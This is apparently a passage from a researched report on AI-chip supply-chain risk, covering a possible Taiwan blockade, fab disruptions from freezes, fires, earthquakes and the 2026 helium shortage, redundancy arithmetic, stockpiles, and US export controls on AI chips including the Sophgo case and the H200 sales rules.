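A blockade could stop Taiwan's fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy. It generates nearly half its electricity from gas, and its stocks of liquefied gas last about 11 days. It has more coal, enough for about seven weeks in war games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, published in 2025. The government could ration power, but TSMC uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity and would compete with homes and hospitals for it.

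Even with power, a fab would stop before long without new supplies of photoresist, which spoils after some months, and of gases, spare parts and bare wafers. ASML and other toolmakers keep engineers in Taiwan and diagnose faults with the help of specialists abroad. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make its fabs inoperable because they depend on these outside supplies and support. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could also disable EUV machines remotely.

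These facts make a captured fab much less valuable than one might expect from its machines. China would have the buildings, and perhaps some of the staff, but not the support of the Dutch, Japanese and American firms that keep the machines working. If China reached a settlement with those countries, it could eventually restart production, provided the fab had not been destroyed.

For customers, the difference is mainly in how long the outage lasts. If a blockade stops an undamaged fab for three months and its engineers need two more to restart it, the fab loses five months of output. Replacing a destroyed fab could take four years, nearly ten times as long. Recovery would take longer still if a war destroyed many fabs, because their owners would all need new machines at once. If 150 EUV machines were lost, ASML would need over two years to replace them at its 2026 capacity of about 65 a year,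 even if it sold none to anyone else.

Without Taiwan, TSMC's Arizona fab would still have power and could go on buying materials, so it could keep making existing designs. But TSMC would have trouble supplying it with new masks, experienced process engineers and the next generation of technology.

### Do the fabs protect Taiwan?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry makes an attack less likely. The argument is that China buys many chips from Taiwan, so a war would damage its own economy, and that other countries, above all the United States, also need those chips, so they have a reason to help defend the island. President Tsai Ing-wen used the term in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

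Bloomberg's figures give some support to the claim about China. In its blockade scenario, China loses 8.9% of its output in the first year and the United States loses 3.3%. In the war scenario, the losses are 16.7% and 6.7%. But most of China's loss comes from the collapse of its trade with other countries rather than from missing Taiwanese chips, so China would lose much of that output even if TSMC did not exist.

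Leaders may also accept huge economic losses for a political aim. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners when they went to war in 1914. China's government treats unification as a matter of sovereignty. Its decision about whether to attack could depend less on the supply of chips than on whether it expected to win quickly or feared that Taiwan was moving towards formal independence.

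Taiwan's production of AI chips might even encourage a Chinese blockade instead of deterring one. US export controls stop TSMC from supplying China with its best AI chips, so a halt in Taiwan would hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones. If the Chinese government thought it was losing an AI race, it might see that as a reason to act. This is probably a weak motive by itself, because a blockade would also cut China off from many of the ordinary chips it uses in its exports. The motive becomes stronger as China makes more of those chips itself.

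The argument about American help is equally hard to test. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before TSMC existed, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was still a fairly small company. Chips are therefore not the only reason for American support, but they do seem to matter to some politicians. In 2023, Vivek Ramaswamy, then a presidential candidate, said he would defend Taiwan only until the United States no longer needed its semiconductors. If many leaders think that way, each new Arizona fab weakens Taiwan's protection, though the effect should be small as long as the most advanced chips and nearly all the packaging remain in Taiwan.

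*Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. But demolition would add little to the deterrent because a captured fab would stop working anyway, as Chen Ming-tong, who headed Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022. The threat would also harm Taiwan's people, whose economy depends on the fabs.

### Taiwan's limits on moving its newest processes

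Taiwan's government wants to keep the best technology at home. Since late 2025, officials have described an "N-2" rule, under which a company may use a process abroad only if the process is at least two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan. The earlier rule required a gap of one generation. Taiwan can also block large foreign investments on security grounds, and it punishes the theft of key chip technology with prison.

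So far, construction has delayed production in Arizona more than the rule has. TSMC began volume production of 3 nanometre chips in Taiwan in December 2022, nearly five years before it plans to do so in Arizona. For 2 nanometre chips, the gap will be about four years if the third Arizona fab opens at the end of the decade.

The rule could matter more for A14, the process after 2 nanometre and A16, which TSMC plans to put into volume production in 2028. TrendForce cited an earlier report that this generation would stay centred in Taiwan. TSMC now says it expects to use A14 in Arizona eventually, and AMD says it will buy A14 chips made there, but neither has given a date. If TSMC introduces a generation every two or three years, a strict N-2 rule would keep A14 in Taiwan until about 2032 to 2034. Officials could shorten that delay by counting smaller improvements as separate generations.

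Limits on technology do not directly limit how many older-generation fabs TSMC builds abroad. The US government has pressed for more fabs abroad, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set a goal of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in February 2026 that moving 40% of capacity was impossible.

### The January 2026 trade agreement

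The United States and Taiwan set out the terms for this expansion in a memorandum in January 2026 and signed a broader trade agreement in February. The United States promised to limit its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, including normal duties. In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion directly, and Taiwan's government is to support another $250 billion with credit guarantees to help suppliers move too.

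For chips, the agreement ties tariff relief to American factories. A Taiwanese company that is building a US fab may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of the special chip tariffs that the US can impose under Section 232, a national security law. After the fab opens, the limit is 1.5 times its capacity. For a fab that will process 20,000 wafers a month:

| | Tariff-free imports | US production | Total |
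|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| After opening | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

The company can therefore supply the same amount to American customers in both periods without paying the tariff. To supply more, it has to pay a reduced tariff or build more in the United States. The benefit begins during construction, so a company gains from starting a fab even if the fab takes years to open.

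The general tariff has changed several times since. *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains* (Shu, 2026) reports that in July, a temporary 10% US tariff was about to expire and Taiwan's tariff cuts for American cars were stuck in its legislature. The United States then announced a 10% tariff on certain Taiwanese products, but *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that it would depend on a further investigation into excess industrial capacity. In late November, the Trump administration proposed new tariffs on 14 of the 16 economies in that investigation, with ceilings of 20% to 40%. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reports that US officials promised lower rates for partners with trade agreements, and that Taiwan expected to keep its 15% rate.

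The chip terms remain largely untested because the United States has not yet imposed a broad chip tariff. Taiwan asked in June to settle its quotas and exemptions first, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). In September, Lutnick said a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). By late November, the administration had not announced the details.

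The United States has charged a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced logic chips since January, but imports for American data centres are exempt, as Hsiao (2026) explains in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. The exemption covers most of the AI accelerators the country buys. Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that a review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August. As long as the exemption lasts, Nvidia's customers can import accelerators from Taiwan without paying the chip tariff, so the tariff gives them little reason to pay extra for chips made in Arizona.

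## Earthquakes, fires, frost and helium: what supply shocks have done to chip production

A war over Taiwan would do more harm to chip production than any accident, but chip makers have much more experience with accidents. Since 2021, a freeze, a fire and two earthquakes have each stopped large fabs. In March 2026, the war with Iran cut off about 30% of the world's helium supply, which fabs need, but chip production was barely affected.

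| Shock | Time to recover | Loss | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas freeze, February 2021 (Samsung, Austin) | Over a month | 71,000 wafers; $270–360 million | Warning before the power cut |
| Fire, March 2021 (Renesas, Naka) | 29 days to restart, 97 to full capacity | About 52 days of output | Outside workers, replacement machines |
| Earthquake, April 2024 (TSMC) | Up to three days | NT$3 billion after insurance | No power cut or structural damage |
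| Earthquake, January 2025 (TSMC) | A few days | NT$5.3 billion after insurance; perhaps 10,000 to 60,000 wafers | No structural damage |
| Helium outage, from March 2026 | Not over in December | Higher costs, little or no output | Stocks, other suppliers, ability to pay |

### Four stoppages

The Texas grid failed during the winter storm of February 2021. Austin's public utility warned Samsung of the coming blackout, so the company carried out a planned shutdown of its fab there on 16 February, according to EMSNow's *Blackouts Affecting Samsung's Texas-Based Line S2 Fab*. The fab had nearly 5% of the world's foundry capacity for 300-millimetre wafers. It made display drivers, storage controllers and other chips on processes of 14 to 65 nanometres, far from the leading edge.

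Restarting a fab takes much longer than restoring its electricity. Without power, the clean room loses its filtered air, and furnaces and vacuum chambers drift from their settings. Engineers then have to clean, adjust and test the machines before processing wafers again. SamMobile (2021) reports that Samsung's plant was back at 90% of capacity by the end of March, and DCD, a data centre magazine, says full recovery took over a month. The loss works out to about $3,800 to $5,100 for each of the 71,000 wafers. A Samsung executive told investors that the warning had given the company time to prepare and helped it recover sooner than expected (ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*).

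A month later, a copper-plating machine caught fire at the Naka fab of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the world's car chips. The fire burned about 600 square metres, or 5% of one clean-room floor, and 11 machines, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021). It did not reach the floor above, but wafers must pass through both, so Renesas could not finish any products in the building. An older production line and a wafer-testing building on the same site kept working. Inspectors later found 12 more affected machines, but about three-quarters of the unfinished wafers were still usable, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021).

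Equipment makers, materials suppliers, construction companies and other partners sent as many as 1,600 people a day to help, according to Renesas (2021). The fab restarted on 17 April at just under 10% of its capacity, and Renesas hoped to reach 100% by the end of May (Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021)). It reached 100% on 24 June and expected shipments to return to normal in the third week of July, four months after the fire (Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021)). If the fab met its April targets of 30% and then 50%, and output rose steadily after that, it lost about 52 days of output, more than 40% of it after production restarted.

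TSMC recovered far faster from two strong earthquakes. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of 3 April 2024, more than 70% of its fab machines were running again within 10 hours, and more than 80% in its newer fabs, according to Chen and Lin of the trade paper DIGITIMES. None of its EUV machines were damaged. All its fabs were back to normal within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024).

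The earthquake of 21 January 2025 had a magnitude of 6.4 and released about one-sixteenth as much energy as the 2024 earthquake. It still cost TSMC more, NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) compared with NT$3 billion, according to TSMC's annual report. The 2024 epicentre was off the east coast, while the 2025 epicentre was close to the company's large fabs in Tainan. The buildings were again undamaged, but the company had to scrap wafers in process (TSMC, 2025). TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reports that normal production resumed within a few days.

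Estimates of how many wafers were scrapped differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gives 10,000 to 20,000, or up to about half a day of TSMC's output. Taiwanese press reports relayed by TrendForce total 55,000 or more, about a day and a half of output. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of what TSMC makes in a quarter.

### The helium shortage that did not stop the fabs

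Iranian drone strikes on 2 March 2026 shut Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex, which produces helium as a by-product of natural gas. Two days later QatarEnergy, the state-owned operator, released itself from its supply contracts. Tom's Hardware reported a warning from Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors could spend months moving equipment and revalidating suppliers. In *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, published on 21 March, Chan (2026) expected shortages to start causing problems within a few weeks.

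Taiwan looked especially exposed. Qatar supplied nearly 88% of the rare gases, including helium, that Taiwanese chip makers imported in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). But in June, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that Infineon and STMicroelectronics had lost no production and that TSMC expected no significant impact.

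This is partly because chip companies use only about a quarter of the world's helium. Without Qatar, the other producers still supply about 70% of the usual total, nearly three times what chip companies need. An analyst at Moody's told Petroni and Orru that chip companies hardly care about the price of helium, because their margins let them outbid nearly all other users. Spot prices more than doubled early in the war. GlobalFoundries, which makes older and cheaper chips than TSMC, still expected the shortage to cut its margin by only about half a percentage point each quarter (TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*).

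Stored helium gave buyers time to change suppliers. Gas companies keep helium in underground salt caverns, and the same analyst estimated that these held enough to supply the chip industry for more than a year. By July, the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

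The helium shortage has not ended. Polar Semiconductor, a small chip maker in Minnesota, buys helium from three suppliers, and one of them has limited its deliveries (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Qatar's shipments of liquefied natural gas had recovered to only about half their pre-war level by November (gCaptain, *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels*, 2026). Qatar's energy minister said on 5 December that the damaged gas units at Ras Laffan would restart by mid-2029, which is ahead of schedule but still means more than three years of reduced production (Cabral, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, 2026).

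### A place, a process or a shared input

The earthquakes and the freeze put every plant in the affected area at risk, whatever it made and whoever owned it. The freeze also hit NXP's and Infineon's fabs, which depended on the same local power and water. The Renesas fire began in one process, copper plating, and the rest of the line had to wait until plating was restored. The helium outage resulted from damage in Qatar, but it reduced the supply of an input that fabs on every continent use.

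A single site such as Terafab would avoid some regional shocks. If it made and packaged its own logic and memory chips in Texas, neither an earthquake in Taiwan nor a closed port between two production steps would stop it. But a freeze in Texas could stop every step at once, unless the gas-fired power plants that SpaceX plans there kept running.

Stopping every production step at once does more lasting damage than stopping just one. If an earthquake closes a logic fab for a month while memory is the scarcest part, the memory makers keep producing and store their stacks. The logic fab can make up the lost month later if it has some spare capacity, and the year's output of accelerators may hardly change. A month lost at the scarcest step is much harder to make up. When all the steps share one site, a shock that closes it always stops the scarcest one.

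Putting every production step on one site makes little difference to the harm from a process failure such as a fire. If a supply chain has only one plating line and it burns, production stops wherever the other steps are. Sharing a site can make the damage somewhat worse, because smoke from one step can contaminate the clean rooms of others. Separate buildings on the same campus, each with its own air and water, may be enough to prevent this, since Renesas's other buildings kept working after the fire.

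Putting production on one site gives no protection from a worldwide shortage of an input, and the country the site is in matters more than having a single site. Terafab would be closer to American helium than TSMC is, but it would still depend on the same foreign suppliers of machines and materials. After a fire, it would also need outside help, as Renesas did, because equipment makers would have to supply and install the replacement machines.

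### Comparing four arrangements

To see how these risks add up, suppose that making an accelerator takes six steps, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. Suppose also that each location has a 1% chance per year of a disaster that stops everything there, and that these events are independent.

Suppose each location and each process independently has a 99% chance of working. One integrated site needs its location and all six processes, so it keeps working with probability 0.99⁷. Six separate plants with no backup need six locations and six processes, which lowers the probability to 0.99¹².

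| Arrangement | Chance that production stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One integrated site | 1 − 0.99⁷ | 6.8% |
| Six separate single-source sites | 1 − 0.99¹² | 11.4% |
| Two full integrated sites | (1 − 0.99⁷)² | 0.46% |
| Two suppliers for every step, all on separate sites | 1 − (1 − (1 − 0.99²)²)⁶ | 0.24% |

Without backup, the single site is less likely to stop than the six separate plants, because it is exposed to risks in one place instead of six. The site doesn't have to be unusually safe, since its location could have a yearly risk of nearly 6% before the two were equally likely to stop. With backup, both arrangements are more than ten times safer than the single site without backup, and the separate suppliers are the safer of the two.

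The last two rows both need twelve production lines, so the difference comes from how the lines back each other up. Two integrated sites stop production whenever something fails at each of them. There are seven possible failures at one and seven at the other, which makes 49 damaging pairs. Each pair has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, for a total of about 0.49%. (The exact figure is 0.46%, since simple addition counts some cases twice.)

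Many of those pairs stop production even though every step still has a working line at one of the sites. If logic fails at one site and packaging fails at the other, each site lacks a part that the other could supply. With two suppliers for every step, production stops only when both suppliers of the same step fail. Each supplier can fail through its process or its location, so there are four damaging pairs for each step and 24 in all. The chance that production stops is then about 0.24%.

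The resilience comes from interchangeable parts rather than separate locations. If the two integrated sites could send each other half-finished parts, the only pairs of failures that would stop production would be the same process at both sites, both locations, or one site's location and any process at the other. There are 6 + 1 + 12 = 19 such pairs, and the exact chance of a stop is 0.18%, slightly lower than with separate suppliers. The owner of a large integrated site could therefore gain a lot of resilience by making its dies and memory interchangeable with another company's, but it would give up some freedom to design everything for its own use.

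These figures treat any failure, however short, as a stop, and any two failures in the same year as overlapping. Two month-long failures at random times in a year would overlap only about one time in six, so backup that is ready to use is even more valuable than it appears in the table.

### Where the example breaks down

The most doubtful assumption is that plants fail independently. A single event can disable both a system and its backup, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance of an event that stops every plant, such as a regional disaster or the loss of an input they all use. The chance of a stoppage then rises from 0.46% to about 1.5% with two integrated sites, and from 0.24% to about 1.2% with two suppliers for every step. Most of that risk comes from the common event, so a third supplier would hardly reduce it.

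One earthquake in April 2024 shook TSMC's sites across Taiwan. It reached intensity 5 at the science parks in Hsinchu, Longtan and Zhunan, and intensity 4 farther south in Taichung and Tainan, according to a summary of TSMC's filing by Moomoo, an investment app. Moving production to Texas could recreate the same risk on a smaller scale, because Terafab, Samsung's Taylor plant and TSMC's possible new fab would all be in the state that froze in 2021.

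A distant plant may not work as a backup if it depends on the same inputs as the plant it is meant to replace. Two logic fabs on different continents both need ASML's machines and Japanese photoresist, and nearly all makers of package substrates buy the same Ajinomoto film. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warns that Taiwan, South Korea and Japan avoided broad production problems but now rely heavily on American helium. Other governments have already restricted helium exports during this shortage. Russia imposed temporary controls in April to protect its domestic supply, and China imposed a temporary ban.

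The example also assumes that a second supplier can make the same product. Renesas said its other fabs or outside foundries could technically make about two-thirds of the products from the burned building. It had no alternative for the other third. Leading-edge AI chips are probably harder to move, because designers tailor them to one foundry's process. A customer that counts TSMC, Samsung and Intel as three suppliers of logic chips may have only one for the chip it sells this year.

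Even a compatible supplier needs the customer's approval, which can take longer than the emergency lasts. Nvidia reportedly approved Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E at least a year after SK hynix began producing its own. If a memory plant caught fire and recovered in 97 days, as the Naka fab did, a customer that started testing a new supplier on the day of the fire would still be testing when the plant returned to full capacity. A backup supplier therefore has to be approved before the emergency, and preferably already shipping.

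Replacing lost production also requires spare capacity at other suppliers. Foundries were so busy in March 2021 that Renesas could not immediately outsource all the products they were capable of making, though by mid-April it expected to replace 98% of two months' output of those products. Nvidia has three certified suppliers of HBM4, but if SK hynix's production stopped during a shortage, Samsung and Micron could not replace its expected majority share of the memory for Rubin. They would keep some Rubin production going, but most of it would stop until SK hynix recovered.

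### Why some networks fail suddenly

Each supplier in the example also has suppliers of its own. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2022, model a large economy of firms that buy custom-made parts from each other. Each firm needs *m* different inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each one. A link to a supplier works with probability *x*, and the supplier itself can produce with probability *r*. The chance that the firm can produce is then:

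(1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

Here *xr* is the chance that a given supplier delivers, and (1 − *xr*)ⁿ is the chance that none of the *n* suppliers do. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of getting one input, and raising that to the power *m* gives the chance of getting all *m* inputs. The result becomes the *r* for the next firm along the chain. The calculation starts with *r* = 1, for firms that can buy everything they need off the shelf.

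With two inputs and two suppliers for each, repeating the formula gives these results:

| Chance that each link works | Firms able to produce after 1 step | After 6 steps | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 92% | 69% | 19% |

If each supply link is 90% reliable, backup suppliers make up for nearly all the failures, however long the chain. At 80%, each step passes on slightly more failures than it received, until hardly any firm has everything it needs. For very long chains, the threshold is 27/32, or about 84%. About 79% of firms can produce just above it but almost none just below it, a drop that Elliott and colleagues call a precipice. With only one supplier for each input, a long chain almost certainly fails even if every link is quite reliable.

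A supply network near the precipice can look healthy because it copes well with isolated disruptions such as a fire or a strike. But it is vulnerable to a small shock that weakens all the links at once, such as tighter credit or less reliable contracts. Elliott and colleagues also show that firms' own choices may put a network in this position. Each firm pays for the reliability of its own links but ignores most of the benefit to firms further along the chain. Under a range of conditions, this leaves the network near the precipice, an outcome that a planner who weighed all the costs and benefits would never choose.

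This applies only loosely to the main steps in making an AI chip. The model assumes a vast number of small firms, so no single failure matters, whereas losing TSMC would stop most production regardless of what other firms did. A chain of six steps is also too short for a sudden collapse, as the 69% in the table shows. The model better fits layers further back in the supply chain, such as ASML's thousands of suppliers, and few chip makers can know how close those layers are to failing.

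The model also helps explain why the helium shortage caused so little damage. A fab can use helium from Texas or Qatar, as long as it meets the fab's purity standard. In the model, that makes helium an off-the-shelf input, which never stops a firm from producing. By contrast, a firm that buys mirrors from Zeiss or base dies from TSMC has designed its product around that one supplier's part. A shortage of the same size in those parts would have been far more serious, and outbidding other users would not have helped much, because the firm would have had no other supplier.

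### What stockpiles can cover

Unlike a second supplier, stock needs no requalification, but it eventually runs out, so its value depends on how long the shock lasts. Brian Tomlin's 2006 paper *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies for Managing Supply Chain Disruption Risks* compares holding stock with using a second, more reliable supplier. Tomlin finds that, for a given share of time the main supplier is out of action, stock suits frequent, short interruptions, while a second supplier becomes the better choice as interruptions become rarer and longer. By that logic, a few weeks of stock protects well against earthquakes like those that have hit TSMC, but poorly against the loss of a whole fab.

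After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota asked suppliers to hold two to six months of chips, and in early 2021 it kept its factories running while other car makers were already cutting production. But the shortage outlasted the stocks, and Toyota cut its planned production for that September by about 40%.

The cost of stockpiling parts for AI accelerators depends on which part is scarce. If memory is limiting accelerator output, a designer can store a month of logic dies from a fab the size of TSMC's first in Arizona for roughly the price of the 20,000 wafers, or $350 million. That looks small next to the value of the accelerators the dies would go into, which is about $16 billion at $40,000 each. But if logic is the scarce part, each stored wafer means about $800,000 in lost sales, and few companies will accept that loss to guard against an accident that may never happen.

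Materials are easier to store for years because they don't go out of date with each new chip. But some, such as photoresist, spoil, and liquid helium slowly boils away in its shipping containers, which is why the caverns mattered so much in the 2026 shortage. Private gas companies owned the caverns that helped. St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, recounts that the US government completed the sale of its own helium system to one of these companies, Messer, in 2024.

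Governments are taking more interest in helium. In October, the US Energy Department added it to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. One of the department's officials called the gas a possible "single point of failure". China has moved to build a national reserve, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). Filling it during a shortage will be expensive, since Japan's largest industrial gas supplier raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% in July.

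## US export controls on AI chips: how the rules use the supply chain

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow the Chinese military's use of AI. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, so the policy works only if foreign companies obey American rules. They mostly comply, because hardly anyone can make an advanced chip without American machines and software.

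### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose TSMC makes an accelerator in Taiwan, using Dutch lithography machines, and a Chinese company wants to buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, would work through the case in roughly this order:

1. **The chip.** BIS keeps a list of controlled items. For AI chips, the main test is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The strictest controls start at 4,800, or lower for data centre chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.
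2. **The American technology.** The foreign direct product rule covers a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if a major component of the plant that made it is. TSMC's fabs use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American companies, so the rule covers their advanced chips even though ASML's machines are Dutch.
3. **The destination and the buyer.** A controlled chip needs a licence to go to China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need licences for many more products. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips, has been on it since 2019.
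4. **The licence.** BIS reviews some applications case by case and others with a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse.

TSMC obeys US export controls because the United States could fine it or stop American companies from selling it machines and spare parts. In 2020, it stopped supplying Huawei, which had provided about a seventh of its revenue the year before.

### From chips to memory and foundries

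| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for AI chips above a performance limit, and for equipment to make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, more countries, 13 Chinese companies involved in AI chips added to the Entity List |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more machines |
| January 2025 | Duties on foundries and packaging companies to check their customers |
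| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200 sales to China |
| November 2026 | Controls on rented computing power, licences for five more countries, fewer ways to clear Chinese designs |

The first rule limited both processing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia slowed the data links of its A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to those chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but fast memory, so it is better at running finished models than at training new ones.

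The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most HBM comes from South Korea, but the rule can cover it because the fabs there also use American machines. A Chinese company that has logic dies but can't get HBM can't finish chips that need both, since any chip maker's output is limited by its scarcest part.

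### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a logic die made by TSMC. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. It informed the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Reuters reported that a die Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's accelerator. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

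Gregory Allen of CSIS put the order at more than two million dies, made on TSMC's 7 nanometre process, and Lennart Heim, then at RAND, put it at nearly three million. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two such dies, so the order would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs. In November 2024 the United States told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and two months later it put Sophgo on the Entity List. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

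The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how an order like Sophgo's could get past the export controls, though it does not name the company. Customers can misstate what a chip does, and a contract may forbid the foundry to study the design. The main warning sign for foundries had been a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a modest-looking die and have another company package it into a much more powerful product.

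Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that any logic chip made on a 16 nanometre-class or newer process is a restricted data centre chip. It can overcome that presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if the designer qualifies for "authorized" status because it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, has no Chinese parent and agrees to give the foundry information for BIS. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company has to confirm that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The limit rises in later years for packages without HBM.)

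A foundry can estimate the number of transistors without relying on the customer:

transistors = transistors per square millimetre × die area

A 7 nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. A 400 square millimetre die has about 36 billion, which is below the old warning sign but above the new limit. Any 7 nanometre die larger than about 333 square millimetres now exceeds the limit, and a typical accelerator die is larger than that. A customer could still order small dies and combine them later, so the packaging company needs approval too.

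The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, removes some of these options for designers in countries that need licences for AI chips. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries, and that South Korean foundries and packaging companies could lose business.

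TSMC responded within a day by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Those customers can generally still order 28 and 40 nanometre chips if the chips don't use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC staff now also have to look at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7 nanometre process until the halt, two years after the Sophgo discovery.

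Checks on other designers are also due to tighten. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) requires designers that want to keep their authorized status after 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. Once they apply, they have 180 days before that status lapses.

### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The US has instead loosened its controls on finished chips. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), in return for 25% of the revenue.

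The terms appeared in the Federal Register (2026) in January. BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and the H20 qualify, but the B300, with a TPP of about 60,000, does not. The seller has to show that the export won't delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity from them. Total shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped for US use, so Nvidia has to sell 200,000 H200s in the United States before it can send 100,000 to China. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

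Samples from each shipment also have to be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States and leave again. Nvidia pays a 25% tariff when they enter, which is how the government collects its share. Chips for American data centres are exempt from this tariff.

China's government then became the main obstacle. It had discouraged companies from buying the H20 and was slow to let in the H200. In July 2026, a senior US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing was by then prepared to allow limited purchases to ease a shortage of chips for training. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. But *H200 AI GPUs finally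 reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each buyer's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. This seems inconsistent with the January rule, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

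The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any foreign data centre that will give companies headquartered in China access to a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, or 200 B300s, far too few to train a leading model. The operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked data centres, and it needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

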